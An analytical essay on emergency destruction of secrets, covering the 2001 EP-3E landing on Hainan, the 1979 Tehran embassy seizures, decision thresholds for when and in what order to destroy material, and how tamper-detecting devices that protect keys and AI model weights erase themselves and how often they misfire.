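Osborn's order did not make things clearer. He told the crew over the loudspeakers to prepare to ditch and to begin emergency destruction, but the plan called for doing both only in shallow water. Osborn was probably being cautious, and starting the destruction early was a good decision. But a crew member who heard only "ditch" could reasonably have thought that sinking the plane would protect the secrets.

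The plan made the mission commander responsible for destruction, but on this flight he was also the pilot, and he was using all his strength to keep the aircraft in the air. In practice he had to rely on other officers in the cabin to oversee the destruction, and they had to know what he was planning.

### How the crew missed the change of plan

Before the collision, most of the crew wore headsets connected to the aircraft's intercom. When Osborn told them to prepare to bail out, they took off the headsets to put on parachutes and helmets. The damage had made the cabin so noisy that people in helmets could hardly hear each other shout or make out the loudspeakers. Once the destruction began, nobody behind the navigator's station plugged a helmet into the intercom, because the cord would have stopped them moving around.

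Nobody in the cabin heard the pilots discussing Lingshui over the intercom, and Osborn did not announce the decision over the loudspeakers. He told the senior evaluator, the officer in charge of the eavesdropping, face to face, but the senior evaluator did not pass it on. Many of the crew realized they were landing only when they saw land through a window or heard the wheels come down. Even Vignery, who had been in the cockpit when the fighter hit, told The Aviationist that he went to his ditching station assuming they would come down in the sea.

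The mistake did the most harm among the people who handled communications intelligence, which is information from other countries' intercepted messages. Their officer assumed that the aircraft would ditch and decided not to throw the secret material out. The operators had packed papers into locking leather satchels to jettison, but then put the satchels in a cabinet. They stowed a laptop undamaged in the galley, though it held some of the most sensitive software on the aircraft. Several people who saw the satchels go into the cabinet thought they should be thrown out of the hatch, but nobody told the officer.

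Under the 6,000-foot rule, keeping the material aboard was correct if the aircraft was about to ditch in deep water. But the officer could have made a better choice without knowing whether the pilot planned to ditch or land. If the aircraft ditched, the crew would lose the satchels anyway, so throwing them out first would do almost no harm. If it landed in China, keeping them aboard would hand them over. Jettisoning them protected the secrets reasonably well in both cases, while leaving them in the cabinet did so only if the aircraft ditched.

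The main argument against jettisoning was the danger to the crew. The senior evaluator was throwing things out of an open hatch over the right wing, and three people had to hold him so the rush of air did not pull him out. The crew accepted that risk to get rid of papers and laptops belonging to the operators who studied radar signals. Throwing a few more satchels out of the same hatch would have added only a little to the risk.

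### Destroying things too soon or in the wrong order

The crew threw out most of its keys and much of its material on radar signals. But they had no agreed order for the work, and some of what they did in the first minutes left them without things they still needed.

The crew lost radio contact first. Just after the collision, the operator of the secure communications equipment repeatedly tried to send "GOING DOWN" over one of the aircraft's secure networks. Nobody received the message, and the attempts ended when the crew destroyed the equipment. The navigator's distress call on a separate satellite network got through, so commanders knew the aircraft was in trouble. The satellite radio then lost its frequencies when someone cut the power, and commanders heard nothing more until the aircraft was on the ground.

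The crew restored the link at Lingshui because the senior evaluator remembered the frequency and they had forgotten to zeroize the radio's key. They had already destroyed the paper keys for that radio, so if they had zeroized it as they should have, they could not have used it to contact home.

A working link might also have helped them land with permission. The pilots called Lingshui repeatedly on 243.0 MHz, the emergency frequency that American military pilots learn to use, but nobody answered. Chinese military aircraft used a different band. The operators in the cabin knew Lingshui's frequency because they had been listening to it that morning, but nobody in the cockpit asked them. An American listening station in Hawaii had also been following it and could have supplied it over a secure radio. Osborn's explanation for the silence was that the controllers did not have time to get permission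 from their superiors. Both explanations may be true. According to Osborn, the second Chinese fighter pilot asked for permission to shoot the EP-3E down and did not get it, so a clear explanation of why the aircraft was coming could have mattered a great deal.

Cutting the power also locked a tape of intercepted Chinese naval communications inside a portable recorder. China later returned the recorder without the tape. The crew could have thrown the tape into the sea if they had removed it before cutting the power.

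The navigator had gathered some secret documents and most of the keys into a metal box. Somebody took the box from her and battered equipment with it until the box burst open and scattered its contents around the cabin. The crew then spent time picking up the contents before they threw the box out. If they had thrown it out at once, they would have got rid of the most urgent secrets in the first few minutes.

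Destroying the pilots' emergency checklists was potentially the worst of these mistakes because it made a crash more likely, though Osborn landed safely without them.

Starting the destruction later would have avoided some of this, but it would have left less time for everything else. A fixed order of destruction would have worked better. The crew could have thrown out the key box and the tapes first, and kept one secure radio and its key until the end. The checklists should not have been on the list of things to destroy.

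### Twenty-six minutes on the ground

The crew stayed on the aircraft for 26 minutes after it landed. More than 20 Chinese military personnel, six to eight of them carrying rifles, surrounded it but did not aim at the crew or try to force their way in. Osborn kept the engines running for about ten minutes. In Frontline's *Interviews*, he says he shut them down one at a time so the crew could keep talking to their commanders.

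He used this time to report what had happened, not to finish the destruction, which he thought was already done. According to the U.S. Navy and NSA, neither he nor the senior evaluator asked the crew what was left or had anyone search the cabin. The communications intelligence officer did not tell them that all of that group's papers and computers were still aboard. Several others also knew that a lot of secret material remained but did not say so. The crew only tore up loose papers and tapes and scattered the pieces. People on the Pueblo had also assured Bucher that the destruction was going well when it was not.

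It was too late to throw anything into the sea, but the crew could still have damaged the laptop that was intact. They might not have been able to destroy its data, since the aircraft's hatchet had probably destroyed only one of three laptop disks. In 26 minutes they could perhaps have opened the laptop and broken the disk by hand, if anyone had known this was necessary.

Osborn did not ask his commanders for instructions, and he cut the radio link before senior officers could get on the line. He told Frontline that he had no time to ask, since armed men were surrounding the aircraft and demanding that he shut off the power. Critics in 2014 also objected that he had broken an old naval tradition by giving up his aircraft within minutes of landing, a criticism he dismissed as "armchair quarterbacking". Holding out would have protected the secrets only if the crew had used the time to destroy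 them. Since Osborn believed the secrets had already been destroyed, he had little reason to risk a confrontation.

### Was there enough time?

The U.S. Navy and NSA concluded that the crew had enough time to jettison all the sensitive material. That seems harsh, because the crew probably had only 15 to 20 of the 29 minutes to work. They spent the first few minutes preparing to bail out, and they had to strap in as the aircraft approached land.

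The conclusion is still convincing for anything the crew could carry. The operators had already packed many of the papers and passed some toward the open hatch. They could also have moved the carry-on computers, and two laptops did go out. The crew could not have removed the equipment built into the aircraft, but one or two people could have lifted the items whose loss did the most damage. So landing on Hainan did not in itself give China the secrets. If the crew had known about the landing and emptied the cabinet, Osborn could have saved their lives and lost much less secret material.

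The investigators named poor training as the primary cause of the losses. Only one of the 24 crew members had ever taken part in an emergency destruction drill in flight. Fifteen had learned something about the procedures but never practised them, and eight had no training in them. The squadron trained in the United States and the communications intelligence operators in Japan, so a full crew often met for the first time on its first mission. The aircraft carried the emergency plan, with a checklist for each person, but nobody consulted it. The senior evaluator left it where it was because he thought there was no time.

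The crew had good excuses. They had just fallen 14,000 feet, and the investigators thought they were all in some degree of shock. Jeremy Crandall, who had turned 20 two days earlier, told The Wire China that he became afraid only once there was a chance of surviving. But amid the same noise and shock, the crew prepared to bail out largely as they should have. One of them told The Intercept that they had done parachute drills "about a million times" but had never practised destroying secret data. This comparison is a good test of how much practice helped, and it strongly supports the investigators' view.

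Poor training explains why people smashed screens and control panels, which were fragile and within reach, while the more important parts behind them survived. It is a weaker explanation for the satchels in the cabinet, which the operators had packed properly but kept because their officer was wrong about where the aircraft was going. A well-drilled crew would have been more likely to check, but if the senior evaluator had simply told them the destination, that would probably have saved more secrets than better technique in smashing the equipment.

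Osborn thought the crew had done "a great job", and pointed out to Frontline that the aircraft was a mess inside. That is weak evidence, because a crew can wreck a cabin and leave the disks readable. In their assessment, the U.S. Navy and NSA called the crew's overall performance in protecting secret material "poor". The Intercept wrote that the assessment vindicated Osborn and the crew, and mostly blamed the military for failing to prepare them. That is fair about the flying but too generous about the destruction, since the investigators also thought that a better-trained crew would likely have avoided losing any sensitive material.

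They also accused the organizations above the crew of "systemic complacency". In the months before the collision, Chinese fighters had come within 50 feet of American reconnaissance aircraft four times, and once within ten. Washington complained to Beijing in December 2000, but nobody gave the crews new instructions. They had no list of countries where they could or could not land in an emergency, and no guidance on what to do with secret material, or with the aircraft itself, if they had to land in China. The same crew did carry radio frequencies, standard phrases and a checklist in Russian for Russia, with which the United States had an agreement.

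Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, had worried about a collision. He told The Wire China that he had expected one to bring down both aircraft and leave him with a search and rescue, and that he had not spent much time thinking about a landing on Hainan. Osborn, who was 26 and on his first deployment as a mission commander, had a few minutes to work out what to do.

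## How can the right moment be calculated?

If a commander destroys sensitive equipment and no captor arrives, the equipment is wasted. He can calculate how likely capture must be to justify destroying it, and he can do most of this calculation before he leaves port.

### The threshold for a single decision

Suppose a commander must decide now, and only once, whether to destroy the equipment, and that destruction is instant and complete. Let C be the harm from losing the use of the equipment, L the additional harm if a captor gets it intact, and p the probability of capture.

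If he destroys the equipment, he loses C whatever happens next. If he waits and the threat passes, he loses nothing. If he waits and the captor comes, he loses C + L, since he loses the use of captured equipment anyway. Waiting therefore costs him p × (C + L) on average, and he should destroy the equipment when that is more than C:

p > C / (C + L)

If the secrets are worth 19 times as much as the use of the equipment (L = 19C), the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. If they are worth three times as much (L = 3C), it is 1/4, or 25 percent.

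A commander who destroys his equipment when the chance of capture is 5 percent will do so needlessly 19 times out of 20. He loses 19C in total from those false alarms, and avoids an extra loss of 19C from the one capture he prevents. He therefore breaks even at 5 percent, and at any higher chance of capture, destroying the equipment is better than waiting.

C can change during an emergency. After the collision off Hainan, the EP-3E's crew had no further use for its eavesdropping equipment on that flight, so C was little more than the price of replacing it, while the radios had become more valuable than before. Expired keys have no use, so C and the threshold are both zero.

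If destruction prevents only a fraction f of the extra loss, the threshold rises to C / (C + fL). With L = 19C, a method that prevents half the loss raises it from 5 to about 10 percent. The Pueblo's crew put only roughly 5 percent of her intercept equipment beyond repair, and a method that prevents only 5 percent of the loss raises the threshold to 51 percent. A crew therefore has little reason to wreck a working receiver on weak evidence of imminent capture if the captor can repair it.

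### The latest safe starting moment

When destruction takes time, the commander also has to decide when to start. If capture will come at time T and destruction takes D, the latest safe time to start is T − D. For the ship with 60 minutes of warning and 40 minutes of work, that was minute 20.

The commander should wait until minute 20 before comparing the probability of capture with his threshold, because waiting until then does not endanger the secrets and the evidence may improve. After minute 20, each minute of delay leaves some of the work undone if capture comes. If the work goes at an even pace, each of those minutes adds a fortieth of L to the loss. With L = 19C, starting a little over two minutes late then does as much harm as a complete false alarm. With L = 3C, the same harm takes a delay of more than 13 minutes.

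A commander doesn't know T or D exactly, so a cautious one would subtract the longest plausible destruction time from the earliest plausible capture time. Suppose capture could come 45 to 75 minutes after the first sign of danger, and destruction could take 30 to 50 minutes. The latest safe start is then five minutes before the first sign of danger. No trigger can be that early, so the only remedies are to carry fewer secrets or to find a faster way to destroy them.

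The next table uses invented numbers to show the value of speed. At minute 20 the probability of capture is 10 percent, and by minute 59 the commander knows for certain whether capture will happen.

| | L = 19C | L = 3C |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 5% | 25% |
| Right choice at minute 20 if destruction takes 40 minutes | Destroy | Hold off |
| Average cost of that choice | C | 0.4C |
| Average cost if erasure takes one minute and he decides at minute 59 | 0.1C | 0.1C |

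A commander who needs a long time to destroy his equipment, and whose secrets would be very damaging if captured, has to act on weak evidence. Nine times out of ten he destroys equipment that would not have been captured, but destroying it is still the right decision each time. If he could erase the secrets in one minute, he would keep the equipment in those nine cases and still protect the secrets in the tenth. Fast erasure is therefore most valuable when the secrets are most damaging.

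The deadline in the calculation, T, should be the moment when the crew loses the ability to destroy the equipment, not the moment of capture, because the calculation only works if somebody can still give the order in the last minute before T.

### Updating on three warning signs

Bayes's rule is the standard way to revise a probability as evidence comes in, and it is easiest to use with odds. When a sign appears, the commander multiplies the odds of capture by how often that sign appears before captures, divided by how often it appears in harmless encounters.

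In this example, every number is invented. The commander starts with a 1 percent chance of capture, which is odds of 1 to 99.

| Minute | Sign | Seen in captures | Seen in harmless encounters | Ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An armed boat approaches with its guns manned | 80% | 20% | 4 | 4 to 99 | 4% |
| 15 | The boat threatens to open fire | 60% | 20% | 3 | 12 to 99 | 11% |
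| 45 | An armed boarding party comes close | 90% | 10% | 9 | 108 to 99 | 52% |

A commander with L = 19C passes his 5 percent threshold at minute 15. He can still wait until minute 20 in case the boat leaves. If it hasn't left by then, he should give the order.

A commander with L = 3C puts the probability of capture at 11 percent when the latest safe moment passes, so he holds off. His estimate first passes his 25 percent threshold at minute 45, when it reaches 52 percent and there is time for only three-eighths of the work. Because he can now prevent only three-eighths of the loss, his threshold has risen to 47 percent. His estimate is still slightly above that, so he should start.

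The absence of a sign is also evidence. If the boat had made no threat by minute 15, the odds would have halved and the probability would have dropped to 2 percent.

The percentages for each sign have to come from encounters in which the earlier signs had already appeared. A boat that mans its guns is more likely to threaten to shoot, even if its captain is bluffing. A commander who treats the signs as unrelated will count the same hostility several times and become sure of capture too soon.

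### Sequential tests and quickest detection

Statisticians have studied problems like this since the 1940s. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) is the founding paper, and a companion, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), explains the method for practical use. The investigator first decides how much risk of each kind of error to accept, then collects evidence until it is strong enough to choose between the two actions.

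Wald's test multiplies the same ratios as the table above, but leaves out the starting odds. If the commander accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 1 percent risk of a missed capture, he gives the order once the product passes about 20, and stands down if it falls below about 1/95. In the example the product goes from 4 to 12 to 108, so he would give the order at minute 45, far too late for a crew that needs 40 minutes. The test doesn't account for a deadline, and suits cases where waiting for another observation does little harm.

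It also assumes that the answer is fixed from the start, as it would be if the boats had left port with orders to seize the ship. But boats sent to harass a ship may receive new orders on the way. The British statistician E. S. Page dealt with such changes in 1954, in work on factory inspection. In his cumulative sum, each observation gets a score, positive if it is more typical of danger and negative if it is more typical of calm. The observer adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises the alarm when it reaches a set level. Without the reset, three quiet weeks at sea would build up a large negative total, which the scores from a sudden attack would take a long time to cancel.

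This field is now called quickest detection. The 2013 survey *Quickest Change-Point Detection* describes the field's aim as recognising a change from as few observations as possible while keeping the risk of a false alarm tolerable.

Shiryaev (1963), in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, formalized the tradeoff between fast detection and false alarms. A "disorder", here an attack, begins at an unknown moment, and the observer wants the shortest average delay in detecting it for a given probability of a false alarm. The best method is to track the probability that the disorder has already begun, given the observations so far, and raise the alarm when that probability reaches a set level. A lower level shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. Page's method doesn't require an estimate of how likely an attack is, but it generally has a longer average delay for the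 same probability of a false alarm. Shiryaev also solved a version that fixes the average time between false alarms, which suits a sensor that operates for years.

The theory supports the idea of a probability threshold, but its usual penalty for delay doesn't quite fit emergency destruction. In *Bayesian quickest detection problems for some diffusion processes* (Gapeev and Shiryaev, 2013), for instance, the penalty grows either steadily or exponentially. For a crew with secrets to destroy, delay does no harm until the latest safe moment and great harm afterwards. The right threshold therefore starts high, falls to about C / (C + L) at the latest safe moment, and then rises again because there is less and less left to save.

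### What to destroy first

A crew can usually decide whether and when to destroy each item separately. Each has its own C, L and destruction time, and therefore its own threshold and latest safe moment.

W. E. Smith's ratio rule, a well-known result in scheduling theory, gives an order for the work. *Elements of Scheduling* (2020) has a chapter centred on it, by Lawler, Queyranne, Schulz and Shmoys. According to lecture slides from the University of Southern Denmark, the next job should be the one with the highest weight divided by its processing time. Here the weight is the damage if the item is captured, so the crew should start with the item whose capture would do the most damage per minute needed to destroy it.

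Suppose, for example, that a set of spare key lists would do 30 units of damage if captured and takes two minutes to burn, while a stack of reports would do 60 units and takes 30 minutes. Burning the reports first leaves the keys exposed for 30 extra minutes, or 30 × 30 = 900 damage-minutes. Burning the keys first leaves the reports exposed for two extra minutes, or 60 × 2 = 120 damage-minutes. If capture is equally likely in every minute, the keys should go first, although the reports would do twice as much damage. *Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling* extends the rule to costs that shrink over time, which covers the case where later minutes count for less because the captor may already be aboard.

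The following table applies the rule to a small set of invented items.

| Item | Damage if captured | Minutes to destroy | Damage per minute | Does the crew still need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare key lists | 30 | 2 | 15 | No |
| Radio and its key | 10 | 1 | 10 | Yes, until the end |
| Laptop with analysis software | 40 | 5 | 8 | No |
| Secret reports | 60 | 30 | 2 | Hardly |
| Receivers | 20 | 100 | 0.2 | Only if the mission continues |

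If the crew has ten minutes, it can destroy the key lists, the laptop and a tenth of the reports, which prevents 76 units of damage. Starting with the reports would prevent only 20 units. The radio ranks second by damage prevented per minute, but the crew should destroy it last, along with anything secret the pilots need for landing.

The ratio rule can go wrong when the crew knows exactly how many minutes it has and partly destroying some items is useless. Of the sets of items it can destroy in that time, the crew should then choose the one whose capture would do the most damage.

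Official priority lists follow much the same order. *Emergency Destruction*, a US Army course text, lists nine priorities for code material. Old and current keys come first, the sensitive pages of equipment manuals sixth, and parts of the machines seventh. A companion text, *Emergency Measures*, tells commanders to consider moving or locking up material before destroying it. In a short civil disturbance, for example, they might destroy the old keys, send away the future ones and lock up the equipment. Moving material first makes sense because it can be brought back, so C is only the cost of transport and the threshold for moving it is very low.

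The Navy Reserve Forces Command's *Emergency Action Plan for Classified Material and Communications Security Material* (2024) spreads the work over several stages. When a threat is possible, the staff reduce what they hold. When an attack is probable within one to several days, they destroy old keys, reserve keys and manuals they don't need. They destroy the rest only when an attack is imminent. The stated purpose of the early stage is to make the final destruction quick. In the earlier example, cutting the final work from 40 minutes to 10 would move the latest safe moment from minute 20 to minute 50, by which time the commander would have seen the boarding party.

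The plan's list for complete destruction puts all current keys in the first group, with no exception for a radio still in use. On a damaged aircraft, following that order could leave the crew without radio contact, though it may be reasonable for a vault in Norfolk, Virginia.

Destroying the most sensitive material first also limits the damage if the machines fail. A mob attacked the US embassy in Tripoli, Libya, in late 1979. In *Duty and Danger Escaping the Burning U.S. Embassy in 1979 Libya* (2019), an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), a diplomat recalls not knowing that the shredding equipment's vacuum pump had to be switched on. Shredded paper piled up until the equipment stopped working, and tear gas drifted into the vault through the air vents. The staff had to leave after about an hour, but by then they had destroyed all the most sensitive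 documents.

### The Tehran embassy in February and November 1979

The US embassy in Tehran was attacked twice in nine months, so it may show how an earlier alarm affects later readiness. In January 1979 a revolution drove out the Shah, Iran's pro-American ruler. The embassy expected trouble, and according to *Accelerating Transformation*, a chapter of the State Department's official security history, Ambassador William Sullivan shipped most of the classified files to Washington. On 14 February, 75 guerrillas climbed the compound wall and opened fire. The staff retreated to the communications vault, shredded documents and destroyed the code equipment. Iranian forces came to their aid, and the attack ended after about two hours.

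The attackers did break into the main building in February, so the destruction then was not really a response to a false alarm. But the Americans soon had their embassy back, so the destruction affected what they did next in some of the same ways a false alarm would have.

The State Department fitted the building with steel doors, cameras and remote-controlled tear gas. That summer, several agencies sent many boxes of secret files back to Tehran. Daugherty, who arrived as a new CIA officer in September, writes in *A First Tour Like No Other* that the files came back because officials expected better relations with Iran and had improved the building's security. The defence attaché's office alone had sent away more than 30 safe drawers of material. The political section had over 24 drawers of files, and the economic section had about as many.

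The February attack led to stronger doors, which became a reason to keep more secret papers behind them. This is the best-supported link between the two events. Keeping more papers there is a mistake unless the stronger doors add more time than the extra papers take to destroy.

The CIA's office in the embassy was more careful. It kept working files for only three months, and never more than the staff could destroy in 30 minutes. In effect, it chose D in advance and limited its secrets to fit. Daugherty dates the arrangement to early summer but does not say that February was the reason.

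At about 8:45 on the morning of 4 November, Daugherty heard a crowd outside and ignored it because demonstrations were frequent. Ahern (2023), who was the CIA's station chief, writes in *Iran, A Protracted Stay, 1979–81* that sometime between 10 and 11 he saw several young Iranians wandering about below his window. They "looked harmless", so he watched them and went on dictating. He decided to destroy his files once there were enough of them to besiege the building and an assistant security officer told him that some had demanded to be let in.

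That was just early enough. The machine that ground paper to powder broke down about a third of the way through, and Ahern's staff fed the rest into an old shredder. According to Daugherty, they finished around noon, some 20 minutes before the embassy surrendered. But the shredder only cut paper into strips, which the captors put back together. One restored document helped them identify an Iranian newspaperman who worked for the CIA. Iran later executed him, and Ahern still fears that the document gave the man away. Ahern and his assistant had also overlooked an envelope containing a report on the station's activities.

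Ahern kept the radio until the end. He gave up secret transmission so that he could describe events to headquarters as they happened, and signed off when he heard the militants pounding on the door. Then he checked that his people had destroyed or disabled the code and radio equipment.

The rest of the embassy did much worse. The staff moved upstairs behind the steel door and left the first-floor files to the intruders. They didn't destroy the political section's files upstairs either, although nearly three hours passed between the first intrusion and the surrender. The security officer who could have directed the destruction had gone out to reason with the crowd, and the militants had captured him.

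The evidence is too thin to show that anyone delayed destruction in November because the danger had passed in February. According to ADST's introduction to an interview with Bruce Laingen, the diplomat in charge of the embassy, the February seizure had ended quickly and few people expected the new one to last. Daugherty thought of burning the shredded strips but left them because he expected the authorities to disperse the mob within hours. That could reflect complacency, but the Iranian foreign minister had also personally promised to protect the embassy, which was reason enough to expect help. Ahern remembers that February had left everyone "a little on edge", and Daugherty was dismayed to see so much paper in a building that a mob could take again.

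### Weak points in the calculation

L is the hardest number to estimate. Some of the embassy's files went back to the mid-1950s, and Daugherty thought they had at most historical value. But the captors could use them to list the Iranians who had visited the embassy over 25 years, and hundreds of people were accused of spying. Whoever sent the files back had probably not counted this harm, which fell mostly on Iranians rather than on the agencies that owned the files.

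Since L is uncertain, the commander should use its average rather than its most likely value. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that some old files are nearly harmless (L = C) and a 10 percent chance that they are disastrous (L = 100C). The most likely value, C, gives a threshold of 50 percent, while the average, 10.9C, gives about 8 percent. For files that nobody in Tehran needed, C was close to zero, so even a small L would have been a reason to leave them in storage.

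The adversary also chooses many of the signals. CIA's *Iran* (1981), a study of the embassy seizure, found that the militants had hidden their preparations. They banned weapons and entered the compound as demonstrators. Three days before the seizure, a crowd of at least 4,000 had chanted outside the embassy and gone home in the early afternoon. The study found no evidence that this protest was a rehearsal, but the protest made the next crowd look ordinary. Under Bayes's rule, a sign that appears as often before harmless protests as before captures has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds of capture.

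The signs an attacker can't hide, such as breaking down the door, tend to come late. A crew with slow destruction methods has to rely on earlier signs, which the attacker can hide, or fake to make the crew destroy its own equipment.

Commanders also know that their superiors will judge them by the outcome. A captain who destroys his codes at a 10 percent risk of capture will usually return with a ruined mission and no proof that he was in danger, whereas if he waits, he will usually return with everything intact and face no questions about the risk he took. If he expects equal blame for a false alarm and a missed capture, he will wait until capture is more likely than not, even if his country would want him to act at 5 percent.

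His superiors can correct this by setting the threshold before he sails and judging him afterwards on what he knew at the latest safe moment. A captain who burned his codes at 10 percent could then show that he had followed his orders.

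## How does a device detect tampering and erase itself, and how often is it wrong?

A self-erasing device wipes its keys whenever it gets a sensor reading that its designers classed as tampering, with nobody there to overrule it. The erasure is fast and thorough, but the detection is less reliable. Manufacturers publish very little about how often their devices erase themselves by mistake.

### From the sensor to the erased key

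Designers put the secrets inside an enclosure with sensors. The simplest sensor is a switch that opens when someone lifts the lid. A mesh of fine conducting tracks in the enclosure's walls gives better protection, because a drill that breaks a track changes the mesh's electrical resistance or its capacitance (how much charge it holds). *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report on securing AI chips, suggests adding sensors for radiation, lasers, temperature and abnormal voltages.

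The manufacturer records a reference reading while the device is still in a trusted place, such as the factory. Once the device is in use, a monitoring circuit repeats the measurement and compares the result with the reference. The two never match exactly, so the circuit raises an alarm and wipes the key only if the difference exceeds a threshold the designers have set.

Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, describe a system that measures how radio waves travel inside a metal case. At each frequency, it compares the signal strength in the reference reading, a, with the current strength, b:

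d = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²)

If nothing has changed, d is zero. If the signal is a tenth weaker than before, d is about 0.006, and if it is half as strong, d is 0.2, so small drifts count for much less than large changes. The system averages d over all the frequencies and compares the average with the threshold.

The key is stored in volatile memory, which holds data only while it has power. The circuit erases the key by overwriting it or by cutting power to the memory.

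Erasing the encryption key is quick because the key is short. Suppose a vehicle carries 100 gigabytes of encrypted model weights on a disk that can write two gigabytes a second. Overwriting the weights once would take 50 seconds. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, and a circuit can overwrite it in far less than a thousandth of a second. After that, the captor would have to guess the key. Even a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a captor who tried a billion billion of them every second would need about five trillion years on average. The circuit must also wipe any decrypted data in working memory, because a captor could read that data without the key.

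A device can erase itself almost instantly, which should let it wait for very good evidence of tampering, but it may have little warning. A ship's captain can watch boats approach for an hour, while a sealed box may have no usable sign of danger until a drill comes through its wall. The device then has only the time the intruder needs to get from the wall to the memory.

### Meshes, physical fingerprints and radio waves

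A mesh that protects a key in volatile memory needs constant power, even in storage, so manufacturers add a battery. In *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022) point out that the battery shortens the device's useful life. They work on a battery-free alternative, the physical unclonable function (PUF), which derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce.

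One enclosure contains two layers of 16 copper electrodes. When the device starts up, it measures 128 small differences in capacitance between them and uses these to calculate a key that decrypts its other keys. The enclosure doesn't have to detect drilling while the power is off, because there is no key in memory to steal. Even a drill 0.3 millimetres wide would cut two electrodes and change the measurements from which the device derives its key.

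Once the device is running, its keys are in memory, so it needs an alarm again. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the measuring circuit should then switch to constant monitoring and delete the key and any decrypted data if someone tampers with the enclosure.

Radio sensing uses antennas inside a metal case. It can protect a whole server without a mesh, and the owner can open the case for repairs and record a new reference afterwards. Like a mesh, it has to run all the time. Staat and colleagues say the device must treat even a brief loss of power as tampering, because someone could have altered the monitor while it was off.

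| | Battery-backed mesh | PUF enclosure | Radio sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | About milliseconds | 50 milliseconds to measure the enclosure, perhaps seconds to generate the key | 250 to 700 milliseconds per reading |
| Without outside power | A battery keeps the monitor and key alive | No key in memory, and drilling prevents the device from generating it | A battery keeps the monitor and key alive |
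| If the battery dies | The device loses its key | Needs no battery while switched off | The device must wipe its key |

The PUF enclosure also makes false alarms easier to recover from. If cold distorts the measurement at start-up, the device fails to generate its key but erases nothing, and it can probably try again after warming up. If a false alarm occurs while the device is running, an undamaged enclosure can generate the key again after a restart, unless the designers have also made the device destroy the encrypted data.

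### What FIPS 140-3 requires

The US government's standard for devices that hold keys is FIPS 140-3, published as NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It has four security levels and requires automatic erasure starting at the third.

According to an overview by atsec (2019), a company that tests such devices, a level 3 module must detect and respond to the opening of its covers and doors. It also needs a strong enclosure or coating and protection against direct probing. At level 4, detection must cover the entire enclosure, so that drilling through a wall triggers it just as opening the lid does. AMD's *Physical Security* explains that the module should respond by immediately zeroizing all unprotected security parameters, such as keys in readable form.

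The standard also covers heat, cold and abnormal voltage, because an attacker can use them to make a chip malfunction. At level 3, the manufacturer can either build in protection against these conditions or show by testing that they don't compromise security. At level 4, the manufacturer must build in the protection, along with defences against deliberately induced faults.

None of these requirements limits how often a module may erase itself by accident. Level 4 probably makes accidents more likely, because the module must monitor more surface and more conditions can set off a response. This matters more on a truck than in an air-conditioned data centre.

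Level 4 devices are also rare. Petrie and Aarne counted only four on sale in April 2025, from two companies, IBM and Private Machines. None of the experience with these devices came from protecting hot, powerful AI chips. Older devices often have certificates under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, but NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day those certificates would be valid for new systems.

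### The experiments with needles

Staat and colleagues tested radio sensing by having a robot lower metal needles through holes in the lid of a case to imitate an attacker's probe. In an empty metal box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside.

The harder test used a working server for ten days. The robot inserted a 1-millimetre needle to a depth of 40 millimetres. The server alternated between idling and full load in cycles of about three hours, which made the processor's temperature swing by more than 20°C. The radio readings rose and fell with the load even when there was no needle in the case.

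To reduce this effect, Staat and colleagues took 300 readings before the test while varying the load at random, and discarded the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuated most. They then chose a threshold high enough that no reading from the untouched server exceeded it. With laboratory equipment, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. With radio chips that cost less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108. All 117 positions were in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. In other parts, a needle barely changed the signal.

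The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the threshold to fit those same ten days. Even if they had fixed it in advance, 240 hours without a false alarm would show with 95 percent confidence only that false alarms happen less than about once every 80 hours. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours without a false alarm. That is 34 years for one device, but a manufacturer with a large fleet could do it in less than two weeks by testing a thousand devices at once.

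Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, studied how a moving part affects tamper detection by radio. They inserted a 0.3-millimetre needle 20 millimetres into a desktop computer at 250 positions. The system detected every insertion when it used a very wide band of radio frequencies. But a band that wide overlaps with frequencies that regulators assign to other users, so they also tested a much narrower one, and then switched on a ventilation fan inside the case.

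To cancel out the fan's effect, they also put a panel of 64 small reflectors in the case. They could switch how each one reflected the waves, and they adjusted the panel until the fan hardly affected the signal. The table gives the narrow-band results. The first three rows are averages over 50 random panel settings.

| Condition | Untouched readings that would cause a false alarm | Needle insertions missed |
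|---|---|---|
| Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, adjusted panel, same threshold as with the fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Fan on, adjusted panel, new threshold | 0% | 23% |

The panel was a great improvement, but a false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent is far too high for automatic erasure because it applies to each reading. A device that took one reading a second and wiped its key at the first alarm would last 42 seconds on average. To average one false alarm per 100,000 hours at four readings a second, a device could have only one in 1.4 billion readings. A few hundred readings can't show that a system is that reliable, even if none exceeds the threshold.

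### Sensitivity and normal change

A running fan, a hot processor and a needle all move the reading away from the reference. If the designers set the threshold above the largest normal change, the device will miss any attack that changes the reading by less than the threshold. If they set it lower, normal changes will sometimes erase the key. They can reduce both kinds of error at once only by making normal changes smaller or easier to tell apart from an attack, as the adjusted panel did.

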